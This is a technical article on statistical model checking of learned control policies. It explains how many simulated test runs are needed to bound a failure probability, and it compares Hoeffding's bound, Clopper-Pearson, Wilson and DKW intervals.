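# Statistical model checking of learned policies: how many test runs a safety probability needs

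## From a learned policy to an unknown failure probability

Statistical model checking estimates how probable an event is in a system that behaves partly at random. An analyst runs an executable model of the system many times, counts the runs in which the event occurs, and reports their share together with a bound on the chance that the result is wrong. Researchers have applied the method to hardware, biology and cybersecurity, and more recently to learned policies, such as neural networks that steer a robot, a drone or a car. For a learned policy, the event is usually a failure, and the practical question is how many test runs it takes to support a claim like "this policy crashes in fewer than one drive in a hundred".

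### From a decision process to a yes/no trial

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP as a finite set of states, an initial state, a finite set of actions, and a transition function that gives a probability distribution over the next state for each state and each action available in it. In a driving simulator, for example, the state records the position and speed of the car and of the traffic around it, and the actions include braking, holding speed and accelerating. The transition function might give braking at a certain speed on a wet road a 0.9 probability of leading to a clean stop and a 0.1 probability of leading to a skid.

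An MDP leaves open which actions the car takes, so it has a range of failure probabilities, from the lowest crash probability that any policy could achieve to the highest. A policy is a rule that picks the action, here usually a trained network that maps a description of the state to an action. Once the tester fixes the policy, each state has one action and therefore one distribution over next states. If the policy brakes in the wet-road state, for example, only the 0.9/0.1 split for braking matters there. The result is a discrete-time Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities and no choice of action.

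In a Markov chain, the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The probability of failure, p, is the total probability of all paths that reach a bad state within H steps. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the complementary quantity, the probability that the chain induced by a policy satisfies a safety property within h steps. If we record a 1 when the car crashes within H steps and a 0 when it does not, each run is a Bernoulli trial, like a flip of a biased coin that comes up 1 with probability p. The number of failures x in n independent runs then follows the binomial distribution with parameters n and p. The size of the network and the complexity of the traffic affect this distribution only through p.

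Each trial is a whole run, and checking individual decisions would not replace it. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a policy can be robust at every step and still violate safety over a long horizon, because small errors compound and the policy's own actions determine which states it reaches next.

The reduction also works outside finite MDPs. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) check neural controllers for two systems whose states are vectors of real numbers, a pole balanced on a cart and a quadrotor. In their model, the current state, the action and a disturbance determine the next state. Only the starting state, which they draw uniformly from a region, and the sequence of disturbances are random. Each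 run still produces one bit, which records a violation if the controller breaks a safety constraint or if its total reward falls short of a claimed minimum.

### Computing the probability or sampling it

If the chain is small enough, probabilistic model checking can compute p directly, without sampling. Storm, an open-source model checker, starts from the initial state and follows the transition function until it finds no new states, then solves a system of equations over all the states it has found. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) contrasts simulation, which estimates the probability from sampled paths, with Storm, whose result is correct up to a small numerical error.

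The problem is the number of states. Each state is a combination of values, so every added variable (another car in the simulator, say) multiplies the count. Volk and colleagues use the example of a children's board game in which the players pick fruit before a raven arrives. A version with two kinds of fruit and two pieces of each has 90 states, and the full game has around 22,500. Model checkers can sometimes reduce the problem, but not remove it, by exploring only the part of the chain that is relevant to the question.

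Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues (2004), in *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking*, measured how large a model exhaustive checking can handle. They compared PRISM, an exhaustive checker, with their own sampling tool on a workstation with 512 MB of memory. Both tools were tested on the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle in which n processes around a table share n forks and each needs two to proceed.

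| Philosophers | States | PRISM (seconds) | Sampling (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 770 | 0.394 | 35 |
| 10 | 4.21 × 10⁹ | 11.774 | 125 |
| 20 | 1.77 × 10¹⁹ | 137.185 | 387 |
| 25 | 1.14 × 10²⁴ | 2,469.56 | 531 |
| 30 | not built | out of memory | 823 |
| 100 | not built | out of memory | 8,364 |

Sampling was slower on every instance up to 20 philosophers, by a factor of almost 90 on the smallest. It was faster at 25, and from 30 on it was the only method that finished. The hardware is more than twenty years old, and a current machine would raise that limit, but probably not by much, because from ten philosophers upwards, adding five more multiplies the number of states by about 65,000.

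Sampling avoids this because a simulator only has to produce the next state from the current one. It can discard each state as it goes, so memory use stays constant however large the model is. The *Statistical Model Checking* page of PRISM's manual recommends the tool's simulator for very large models because the simulator works from the written description of the model and does not construct the underlying chain. The simulator can treat a neural policy as a black box and query it for an action at each step. The number of runs needed for a given precision does not depend on the number of states either, although longer or slower runs take more time.

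The field has two starting points. In 2002 Younes and Simmons, in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, proposed using statistical hypothesis testing to decide whether a probability lies above or below a threshold. Their method requires only the ability to generate sample paths of the system. Two years later Hérault and colleagues proposed estimating the probability itself, and cited as an advantage over the earlier work that the user knows the number of samples in advance. Legay, Lukina and colleagues, in *Statistical model checking* (2019), date the field from 2002 and call the threshold question qualitative and the estimation question quantitative. Younes and Simmons later noted, in *Statistical probabilistic model checking with a focus on time-bounded properties*, that numerical methods scale poorly and work only for restricted classes of systems,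 but that a statistical answer can be wrong and the analyst can only bound the probability of an error.

### Conditions on the runs

The number of failures follows a binomial distribution only if the test runs meet certain conditions. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) lists them for a learned controller: the policy stays fixed, and the starting states of its test episodes are drawn independently of one another and of training and model selection.

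Runs that share a source of randomness are not independent. If the simulator draws the weather once and uses it for fifty drives, the fifty results give less information about p than fifty drives with separately drawn weather would. If the policy keeps learning between runs, its failure probability changes from run to run, so there is no single p to estimate.

The test runs must also be separate from the runs used to select the policy, which is easier to overlook. Suppose a team has 20 checkpoints of a driving policy, each with failure probability p = 0.02, and runs each one 100 times. The probability that a given checkpoint completes its 100 runs without a crash is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the probability that at least one of the 20 does is about 94%. If the team picks that checkpoint and presents the same 100 runs as its safety test, the clean record is a result of the selection, and the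 checkpoint is no safer than the others. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new runs would fix this.

The last condition is that a finite run is enough to determine whether a failure occurs. With a limit of H steps it always is, since the simulator can stop at the first crash or at step H. Without a limit, a car that has not crashed after a million steps might still crash later, so the tester cannot score the run as a 0. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) explain in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that the simulator must first recognise that the run has entered a set of states that it can never leave and that contains no bad state. The simulator can detect this statistically, given some information about the chain such as a lower bound on its transition probabilities. But it must then store the states it has visited, possibly all of them, so its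 memory use is no longer constant, and part of the permitted error has to cover detection mistakes. Many benchmark models avoid this difficulty because their runs end in single absorbing states that are easy to detect.

Hérault and colleagues instead checked paths of length k and increased k. The probability of an event like a crash within k steps never falls as k grows, so a bounded result gives a lower bound on the unbounded probability. This helps show that something good eventually happens, but safety needs an upper bound, and a low crash probability within H steps doesn't provide one for a longer drive. They also found that the k needed for the bounded probability to approximate the unbounded one might be exponential in the number of states. The choice of H is therefore part of the safety claim, and p always means the probability of failure within H steps.

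### Error, coverage and soundness

The natural estimate of p is the share of runs that failed, p̂ = x/n. Two numbers describe how good the tester wants it to be. The margin of error ε is the largest distance between p̂ and p that the tester will accept, and the error probability δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. Together they give the requirement

P(|p̂ − p| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability refers to the random outcomes of the runs. The literature calls a result of this kind "probably approximately correct": δ governs the "probably" and ε the "approximately". The quantity 1 − δ is the confidence level.

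Some procedures return an interval whose width depends on the data, so the requirement needs a more general form. A procedure's coverage at p is the proportion of intervals that would contain p if the whole experiment of n runs were repeated many times. A procedure is sound if its coverage is at least 1 − δ for every possible p, since the tester does not know p and cannot check whether coverage is high enough at its true value.

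Budde and colleagues found that many existing tools miss this standard, often because they use intervals whose coverage reaches 1 − δ only on average over all values of p. The best known is the Wald interval found in most textbooks, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where z is about 1.96 for 95% confidence. This formula does badly when failures are rare. If no run fails, p̂ is 0 and the interval shrinks to the single point 0. With p = 0.02 and n = 50, that happens in about 36% of experiments, so the coverage of a nominal 95% interval cannot exceed 64%.

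The 95% confidence level is the probability, before the runs take place, that the procedure will produce an interval containing p. Once the runs are done, the interval either contains p or doesn't, so the 95% is not the probability that this particular interval is correct. Suppose p is 0.02 and the tester, using ε = 0.01, obtains p̂ = 0.023. The reported interval runs from 0.013 to 0.033 and contains p. Another set of runs might give p̂ = 0.031 and an interval from 0.021 to 0.041, which doesn't contain p, and no one could tell this from the report.

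The wrong reading appears even in the founding literature. Younes and Simmons first require, correctly, that the test rarely reject a true hypothesis. A page later they misstate this guarantee as a bound on the probability that the hypothesis is true given that the test has rejected it. These two probabilities can differ greatly. For example, if a test passes an unsafe policy 5% of the time and a safe one 80% of the time, and 90 of 100 candidates are unsafe, then on average 4.5 unsafe policies and 8 safe ones pass. So 36% of the policies that pass are unsafe, even though the test passes only 5% of the unsafe ones. Getting from the 5% to the 36% requires knowing how common unsafe policies are among the candidates, and a frequentist guarantee does not use that information.

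### Three questions about one driving policy

In the simulated car example, a failure is a crash within H steps, and δ = 0.05. The number of runs needed depends on what the tester wants to know about p.

In one variant, the true p is 0.02, unknown to the tester, and the task is to estimate it to within ε = 0.01. A sound procedure returns an estimate between 0.01 and 0.03 in at least 95% of repetitions. Hoeffding's bound, the usual way of choosing n, gives 18,445 runs here.

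The tester might instead care only whether p meets a requirement. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* writes one such requirement as P≤0.01(◊ collision), meaning that the probability of ever reaching a collision is at most 0.01; the driving example adds the limit of H steps. This calls for a yes-or-no test. If p is 0.02, the correct answer is no, and the tester may be able to give it well before knowing p to within 0.01. If p is almost exactly 0.01, no practical number of runs will reliably show which answer is correct, so Younes and Simmons define an indifference region, a band around the threshold in which either answer is acceptable.

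In the other variant, the tester sees no crashes and wants to show that p is below 0.01. The estimate is 0, but the tester also needs an upper bound, a value u computed from the runs such that p ≤ u holds in at least 95% of repetitions. The only error that matters is setting u too low, so all of δ can be assigned to it. Curcio and colleagues state this kind of guarantee: if the sampling procedure ends without a violation, then with confidence at least 1 − δ the probability of a violation is at most ε. Here ε is an upper bound on p, whereas in the estimation problem it is a distance from p. The driving example uses 0.01 for both. A policy with p equal to 0.01 gets through 100 runs without a crash about 37% of the time, so 100 clean runs are far too few to show that p is below 0.01 at δ = 0.05.

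## Fixing the number of runs in advance with Hoeffding's bound

The simplest way to estimate the driving policy's crash probability is to decide how many runs to do before starting the first one. Hoeffding's bound gives a sufficient number from the margin of error and the error probability alone:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Okamoto proved the underlying inequality for yes/no outcomes in 1959, and Hoeffding published a more general version in 1963, so the literature uses both names.

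### Where the formula comes from

The proof first bounds the probability that the estimate p̂ = x/n is too high by ε or more. This happens when x − np ≥ nε. For any positive number s, that is the same event as e^(s(x − np)) ≥ e^(snε). Markov's inequality states that a non-negative random quantity reaches a level c with probability at most its mean divided by c. Applied here, it gives

P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−snε) · E[e^(s(x − np))].

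The runs are independent, so the expectation on the right is the product of n identical factors, one per run. The logarithm of one factor is

L(s) = ln(1 − p + pe^s) − sp.

Both L and its slope are 0 at s = 0. Its second derivative is q(1 − q), where q = pe^s/(1 − p + pe^s). Since q lies between 0 and 1, q(1 − q) is never more than 1/4, and a function that starts at 0 with slope 0 and a second derivative of at most 1/4 cannot exceed s²/8. Therefore

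P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−snε + ns²/8).

The right-hand side is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). Exchanging the roles of crash and no crash gives the same bound for an estimate that is too low. Adding the two gives

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²),

and setting the right-hand side to at most δ and solving for n gives the formula. In the driving example, ln(2/0.05) is about 3.689 and 2ε² is 0.0002. The quotient is 18,444.4, so the tester needs 18,445 runs.

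Hérault and colleagues, early users of the method, relied on a weaker inequality, which leads to n ≥ 4 ln(2/δ)/ε². Nimal (2010) pointed this out in *Statistical Approaches for Probabilistic Model Checking*, a master's thesis that extended the sampling methods of the PRISM tool. The weaker inequality requires eight times as many runs as Hoeffding's bound, or 147,556 in the example.

The two inputs have very different effects on n:

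| ε | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4,612 | 6,623 | 9,502 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 26,492 | 38,005 |
| 0.005 | 73,778 | 105,967 | 152,019 |
| 0.001 | 1,844,440 | 2,649,159 | 3,800,452 |

Making δ fifty times smaller roughly doubles n, because n depends on δ only through a logarithm. Halving ε quadruples n. Any other method that averages independent runs also needs about four times as many to halve an absolute margin, because the spread of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

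### Why testers use it

A tester who fixes n this way knows in advance how long the test will take. If a simulated drive takes ten seconds, 18,445 drives take about 51 hours on one machine, or about half an hour on a hundred machines with up to 185 drives each. The machines don't need to communicate until the end, because no result affects how many runs follow. Nimal compared this with methods that recompute an interval as the runs come in. With those methods, the user can't know beforehand when the test will finish, the check itself takes time, and parallel runs have to be done in batches with a check between batches.

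The guarantee also holds for every p, including values near 0, where simpler methods can go badly wrong. The main alternative in Nimal's thesis estimates the variance from the runs and stops once the interval is narrow enough. Like the Wald interval, this interval shrinks to a single point if no run has failed, so Nimal added a rule that accepts a result as the answer after 1/ε − 1 identical results, unless the user has set a different minimum. For ε = 0.01 this means 99 results. A policy with p = 0.02 completes 99 drives without a crash about 13.5% of the time, and the tester would then report a crash probability of 0, which is wrong by twice the permitted margin. The chance of this error alone exceeds the 5% allowed for all errors.

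PRISM offers Hoeffding's bound under the name APMC, short for approximate probabilistic model checking. The user enters two of ε, δ and n, and PRISM calculates the third before simulating. By default, though, PRISM estimates a probability using an interval based on Student's t distribution, a method that Budde and colleagues class as unsound. Their survey covered ten tools that let the user specify ε. Only two of them used a sound method by default, and both used Hoeffding's bound. For years, then, testers who wanted a sound answer at a chosen precision often had no alternative to this bound.

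The formula is also easy to use inside a larger proof. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) describes algorithms that learn an unknown MDP by estimating every transition probability. The standard approach divides δ equally among the transitions and applies Hoeffding's bound to each. The probability that at least one estimate is wrong is then at most the sum of the separate error probabilities, which is δ. The number of samples needed per transition grows only logarithmically with the number of transitions. With 1,000 transitions, each needs 52,984 samples instead of 18,445, less than three times as many. Proofs about shields, which block a policy's unsafe actions, use the bound in a similar way.

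All of this depends on choosing n before seeing any results. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) give the example of computing an interval after 100 samples and again after 200. Each interval is wrong with probability at most δ, but the probability that at least one is wrong can exceed δ. They also call Hoeffding's bound "general and overly conservative", and the driving example shows how conservative it can be.

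### The variance of a rare failure

The formula gives 18,445 runs whether the policy crashes in half of its drives or in one out of fifty, because the proof replaces q(1 − q) with its maximum of 1/4, which removes p from the result.

The variance of a single yes/no outcome is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 1/2 and 0.0196 at p = 0.02, about 12.8 times smaller. The number of runs is proportional to the variance used in the proof, so replacing 0.25 with 0.0196 would reduce it from 18,445 to about 1,446. A strict calculation gives around 1,670, because q is somewhat larger than p when s is positive. With 18,445 runs and p = 0.02, the probability that the estimate misses by 0.01 or more is below 10⁻¹⁷, far below the 0.05 the tester was willing to accept.

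Nimal's measurements show the same effect. He estimated four probabilities with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, one in a model of a server polling its clients and three in models of biological processes. Hoeffding's bound required 18,445 samples each time, while the method that estimates the variance took about 9,400, 9,170, 8,625 and 2,700. The lowest figure, from a model of the circadian rhythm, corresponds to a variance of about 0.07 and so to a probability near 0.08 or 0.92. The other three probabilities were much closer to 1/2. The variance-based method is unsound, so these counts don't establish how many runs a sound method would need, but they do show how strongly the number depends on p.

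But the tester doesn't know p and so can't put p(1 − p) into the formula. Bennett's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's, includes the variance, but the only safe value to enter when p is unknown is again 1/4. Meggendorfer and colleagues prove that Bennett's inequality is then always worse than Hoeffding's. Using fewer runs when failures are rare requires some information about p. The tester can get it from a preliminary sample and use it in a bound that depends on the variance, such as Massart's.

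### The loss that remains at p = 1/2

At p = 1/2 the variance is 1/4, so replacing it with 1/4 does not loosen the bound. The bound still gives nearly twice as many runs as necessary. Budde and colleagues report that an exact binomial calculation gives 9,701.

This loss comes from Markov's inequality. The probability of an estimate that is too high is the mean of a quantity that equals 1 when p̂ exceeds p by at least ε and 0 otherwise. The proof replaces this quantity with an exponential function of p̂ that is never smaller and equals 1 when p̂ = p + ε. The exponential is almost 1 for estimates just inside the margin, where the original quantity is 0, and well above 1 for estimates far outside it, so the bound is valid but larger than the true probability. With 18,445 runs at p = 1/2, the real probability of missing by 0.01 or more is about 0.7%, compared with the permitted 5%.

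At p = 1/2, the relative loss is smaller when the tester wants higher confidence, meaning a smaller δ. For small ε, a normal approximation shows that Hoeffding's bound requires about 2.2 times as many runs as necessary for δ = 0.1, 1.9 times as many for δ = 0.05 and 1.4 times as many for δ = 0.001. Meggendorfer and colleagues prove a corresponding pattern for the Wilson score interval with a continuity correction. As ε approaches 0, the ratio of Hoeffding's number of runs to Wilson's stays above 1 for every δ and increases with δ.

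Hoeffding's bound requires many more runs than needed when failures are rare. If the tester knew that p was close to 0.02, about 750 runs would be enough to estimate it to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. Hoeffding's bound requires more than 24 times as many, the product of a factor of 12.8 from the variance and 1.9 from Markov's inequality. For ε = 0.01, it gives no guarantee below 3,466 runs, because 2e^(−2nε²) is then greater than 1.

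### Graded costs

Hoeffding's inequality doesn't require yes/no outcomes. It holds for any independent quantities that lie between two known limits a and b, with

n ≥ (b − a)² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Meggendorfer and colleagues find it unsurprising that methods designed for the binomial distribution do better than a result as general as Hoeffding's. Yes/no outcomes have the largest variance of all quantities between 0 and 1 with a given mean, so they are no easier to average than graded ones. Their advantage is that p determines the whole distribution of x. Hoeffding's formula does not use this fact, but a tester can use it to calculate the error probability for each p directly.

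The generality is useful when a tester wants more than pass or fail, for example a damage score from 0 to 1 for each drive. But the limits have to hold for every run, which is easy to get wrong. One of Nimal's models simulates a six-sided die with coin tosses and counts the tosses, which average about 3.67. The 18,445 samples given by the yes/no formula produced estimates that were spread far too widely. Nimal then entered 4 as the maximum, and the estimates fell within the margin. But 4 is not a true maximum, because a single run can take five, seven or more tosses. The inequality therefore did not guarantee the good result, which came from the model's actual variance.

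For graded costs with valid limits, Budde and colleagues recommend the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality (DKW). It concerns the cumulative distribution function F(c), the probability that a run costs at most c. Let F̂(c) be the share of the n observed runs that cost at most c. The inequality states that

P(F̂ and F differ by more than Δ at any c) ≤ 2e^(−2nΔ²).

The right-hand side is the same as in Hoeffding's bound, with Δ in place of ε, but this bound holds for every cost level at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, the whole curve F is within Δ = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of F̂.

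The interval for the mean cost runs from the lowest to the highest mean that any curve inside the band could have. Replacing the top share Δ of the observed costs with a gives the lowest mean, and replacing the bottom share Δ with b gives the highest. If 1,000 drives all have a damage score of 0.1, Δ is about 0.043. Hoeffding's inequality then gives an interval from 0.057 to 0.143, and DKW gives one from 0.096 to 0.139. The DKW lower end is closer to 0.1 because changing 4.3% of the scores from 0.1 to 0 has little effect on the mean.

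Budde and colleagues prove that the DKW interval always lies within Hoeffding's and can be as narrow as half its width. It lies within Hoeffding's because replacing one cost changes the sum by at most b − a, so replacing a share Δ of the costs changes the mean by at most Δ(b − a), which is Hoeffding's margin. On 44 benchmark problems with 500,000 runs each, Hoeffding's intervals were on average 1.72 times as wide as the DKW intervals, so Hoeffding's method would have needed about three times as many runs to match them. The gain was large partly because the upper limits on the costs were loose, as they often are in practice.

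DKW doesn't reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the crash probability. When every outcome is 0 or 1, each replacement changes a one to a zero or a zero to a one, which is the full b − a, so the interval is the same as Hoeffding's. For graded costs, a tester still has to plan as many runs as Hoeffding's bound requires, because the worst case is the same. The benefit of DKW there is a narrower interval from the same data once the runs are done.

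The band can also bound quantities that an interval for the mean cannot. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) uses it to bound quantiles and the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average over a chosen tail of the distribution. All these bounds hold together at the same δ, so the tester doesn't have to divide δ among them. With 1,000 drives, the 90% quantile of the damage score, which 90% of drives stay at or below, lies between about the 86% and 94% quantiles of the observed scores. The 99% quantile has no useful upper bound with this many drives, because 0.99 plus 0.043 is more than 1 and the only upper bound is therefore the top of the scale. A useful bound requires Δ below 0.01, and so again more than 18,000 runs.

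## Exact binomial intervals in place of Hoeffding's bound

A tester who fixes the number of runs in advance can replace Hoeffding's bound with a calculation from the binomial distribution. In 1934, Clopper and Pearson published a sound confidence interval based on this calculation. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, their interval requires at most 9,701 runs, while Hoeffding's bound requires 18,445.

### Building the interval from two tests

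Suppose a policy crashes in 20 of 1,000 drives. Could its crash probability be 0.04? If it were, the probability of 20 or fewer crashes would be below 0.1%, so the tester rejects 0.04 as too high. At p = 0.03 the probability of 20 or fewer crashes is about 3%. This is more than δ/2, which is 2.5% here, so the tester can't rule out 0.03. The upper limit u of the Clopper-Pearson interval is the value of p at which this probability equals δ/2. A test in the other direction gives the lower limit l, at which the probability of 20 or more crashes equals δ/2. If X is the random number of crashes and x the number observed, the two limits satisfy

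P(X ≥ x) = δ/2 when p = l, and P(X ≤ x) = δ/2 when p = u.

If x is 0, the lower limit is 0, and if x is n, the upper limit is 1. In the example, the interval runs from about 0.012 to 0.031. Hoeffding's bound gives 0 to 0.063 from the same 1,000 drives.

The limits have a closed form. Imagine drawing n random numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and counting a crash for each number below p. The count has the right binomial distribution, and it is at least x exactly when the x-th smallest number lies below p. The x-th smallest of n uniform numbers follows the beta distribution with parameters x and n − x + 1, so l is the δ/2 quantile of that distribution. The same argument with x + 1 in place of x gives u. Writing B(q; a, b) for the q-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters a and b, the interval is

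[B(δ/2; x, n − x + 1), B(1 − δ/2; x + 1, n − x)].

To prove soundness, let p be the true probability and let c be the smallest result whose lower limit l lies above p. Larger results have higher lower limits, so the interval lies entirely above p exactly when X ≥ c. P(X ≥ c) increases with the underlying probability and equals δ/2 at l, so it is below δ/2 at p. By the same reasoning, the interval lies entirely below p with probability below δ/2. The total probability of missing p is therefore less than δ, whatever p is, and the proof uses no approximation.

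Statisticians often call this the exact method, but as Meggendorfer and colleagues point out, its coverage is above 1 − δ for many values of p. They also found that verification researchers had recently reinvented it in a weaker form. In 2023, Badings and colleagues published an interval that is the Clopper-Pearson interval with δ/n in place of δ. If no run crashes, a tester at δ = 0.05 needs 1,061 runs to get the upper limit below 0.01 with their interval, and 368 with the original.

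### Why an estimate of one half is the worst case

The width of the interval depends on x, which the tester doesn't know before running the test, so a sound plan has to allow for the widest possible interval. Meggendorfer and colleagues prove that the interval is widest when exactly half of the runs fail.

Let q(a) be the 1 − δ/2 quantile of the beta distribution with parameters a and n + 1 − a. The upper limit is q(x + 1). By symmetry the lower limit is 1 − q(n − x + 1), so the width is

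q(x + 1) + q(n − x + 1) − 1.

The two arguments of q always add up to n + 2, and q is concave, meaning that it rises less and less steeply as a grows. The sum of the two values of q is therefore largest when the arguments are equal, which happens at x = n/2.

To plan a test, the tester finds the smallest number of runs n at which the interval for p̂ = 1/2 is no wider than 2ε. Budde and colleagues report n = 9,701 for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. A normal approximation with the largest possible variance gives 9,604, so the exact guarantee requires only about 1% more runs.

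If failures are rare, the interval is narrower than planned. With 194 crashes in 9,701 drives (2%), it runs from about 0.017 to 0.023, a margin of roughly 0.003 instead of the requested 0.01. The tester may welcome the extra precision, but has still done 9,701 runs. Using Clopper-Pearson at a fixed n avoids the extra runs due to Markov's inequality, but not those due to planning for the largest variance.

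UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with timing constraints, also uses Clopper-Pearson intervals instead of Hoeffding's bound. According to UPPAAL's *Confidence Intervals* page, Hoeffding's bound requires 738 runs for ε = δ = 0.05, while UPPAAL needs at most 411. But UPPAAL recomputes the interval after every run, which breaks the guarantee that the interval has when n is fixed.

### A test without failures

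The difference between the methods is much larger when the tester wants an upper bound on p and sees no crashes. The probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With all of δ assigned to the upper bound, the tester solves (1 − u)ⁿ = δ, which gives

u = 1 − δ^(1/n).

For u to be below 0.01 at δ = 0.05, n must exceed ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or about 298.07. So 299 clean runs are enough to show with 95% confidence that the policy crashes in fewer than one drive in a hundred. A common approximation for the 95% upper bound after n clean runs is 3/n, known as the rule of three, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3.

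The one-sided form of Hoeffding's bound places p below p̂ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). When no run fails, p̂ = 0, and bringing this limit down to 0.01 takes 14,979 runs, 50 times as many as the exact calculation requires. Hoeffding's bound needs more runs because it limits the probability of n clean runs to e^(−2np²), while the true value is close to e^(−np). At p = 0.01, each run lowers the exponent by 0.0002 under Hoeffding's bound, compared with about 0.01 for the true probability. The gap grows as the target gets stricter. For an upper bound of 0.001, the exact calculation requires 2,995 clean runs and Hoeffding's bound requires nearly 1.5 million.

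No sound method with a fixed n can show with 95% confidence that the failure probability p is below 0.01 using fewer than 299 runs. If a procedure reported an upper bound below 0.01 after 298 clean runs, it would be wrong too often, because a policy with p = 0.01 completes 298 clean runs slightly more than 5% of the time.

A clean record isn't guaranteed even for a good policy. With p = 0.001, at least one crash occurs in 299 drives about 26% of the time. A tester who expects this can plan a longer test that tolerates a few crashes. The table gives the number of runs after which the one-sided 95% upper bound is still below 0.01:

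| Crashes seen | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

The tester has to choose n before the first run. Starting with 299 runs and extending the test to 473 after a crash would give an unsafe policy a second chance to pass, which the calculation doesn't account for.

### Coverage at every p

A tester can calculate the coverage of any interval method exactly, without simulation. For a given n, the method produces one interval for each x from 0 to n. Its coverage at a given p is the total binomial probability of the x whose intervals contain p. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) does this calculation for 50 runs and 90% confidence. The Wald and Wilson score intervals both fall below 90% coverage for some values of p. Hoeffding's bound, which the paper calls Okamoto, stays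 above 98% for every p, so its intervals are wider than necessary. Clopper-Pearson never falls below 90%, and its intervals are clearly narrower than Hoeffding's.

The same calculation for 50 runs and 95% confidence gives these coverages at three values of p:

| Method | p = 0.5 | p = 0.02 | p = 0.0035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 93.5% | 63.5% | 16.1% |
| Wilson | 93.5% | 92.2% | 83.9% |
| Wilson with continuity correction | 96.7% | 98.2% | 98.7% |
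| Clopper-Pearson | 96.7% | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| Hoeffding | 99.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

After a clean test, the Wald interval is the single point 0, however many runs the test has. For any n, a small enough nonzero p makes a clean test almost certain, so the interval's coverage is almost zero. With 10,000 runs and p = 0.00001, about 90% of tests are clean, so the interval contains p at most 10% of the time. The error is also dangerous, since the tester reports a crash probability of 0 for a policy that can crash.

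Wilson's interval contains every value of p that a hypothesis test based on the normal approximation would not reject. It calculates the variance from the candidate p instead of p̂, so it keeps a sensible width after a clean test. After 50 clean runs it extends from 0 to 0.071. Its coverage is too low for some p near 0, because a single crash can push the lower limit above p. One crash in 50 runs puts the lower limit at 0.00354. If p is 0.0035, as in the table, the interval therefore contains p only when the test is clean, which happens about 84% of the time. With a larger n, coverage falls to about 84% at a smaller p, near 0.18/n. In these cases the interval overstates the crash probability, which is less harmful in a safety test than reporting 0, but coverage is still below the stated 95%.

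The continuity correction widens Wilson's interval slightly to allow for x being a whole number. Meggendorfer and colleagues list the corrected interval among the sound methods, but a later paper by Budde and colleagues, a group that includes all three of them, classes it as unsound at high confidence levels when p is close to 0 or 1. The single-crash case supports the later paper. With 1,000 runs at 95% confidence, coverage falls to 94.9% just below p = 0.000052, which hardly matters. At 99.9% confidence, it falls to 97.9% just below p = 0.000021, so the interval misses p about 21 times as often as permitted.

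Taking this risk gains little. For ε = 0.05 and 90% confidence, Budde and colleagues calculate that a fixed plan takes 288 runs with the corrected Wilson interval and 290 with Clopper-Pearson. Hoeffding's bound requires 600. When p̂ is near 0 or 1, as it usually is in safety testing, Meggendorfer and colleagues found that Clopper-Pearson tends to give a shorter interval than the corrected Wilson method.

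### The case for average coverage

Many statisticians consider Clopper-Pearson too cautious. Agresti and Coull argued in a 1998 paper that approximate intervals are better than "exact" ones. On this view, a 95% interval should be right about 95% of the time on average over the possible values of p, and small shortfalls at some values are acceptable if small excesses at others make up for them. A method whose coverage never falls below 95% must usually have coverage above 95%, so its intervals are wider than this standard requires. If someone used an average-coverage method to estimate thousands of unrelated proportions spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value, and they would be shorter than Clopper-Pearson intervals.

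The weakness of average coverage is that it weights all p from 0 to 1 equally, so values below 0.01 get only 1% of the weight. A method could be wrong every time for those values, have 96% coverage everywhere else, and still average slightly above 95%. Policies that reach a final safety test mostly have small failure probabilities, so a tester would often encounter the values where the method fails. The average could use a different weighting, but the tester would then have to know how p is distributed, as with a Bayesian interval.

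Much of the excess coverage is also unavoidable. In the table, Clopper-Pearson has 98.2% coverage at p = 0.02, although only 95% is required. At that value of p, zero, one, two and three crashes each have a probability above 5%, so a sound method has to include 0.02 in its interval for all four results. Their combined probability is 98.2%, so no sound method can have lower coverage there.

The intervals can be improved at other values. Clopper-Pearson limits the error on each side to δ/2, but soundness only requires the total error to be at most δ. At p = 0.5 with 50 runs, its interval misses p after 17 or fewer crashes and after 33 or more, with a total probability of 3.3%. If it also missed p after 18 crashes, the total would be 4.9%, still within δ, but the error on one side would be 3.2%, which exceeds δ/2. Methods that limit only the total error can therefore shorten some intervals.

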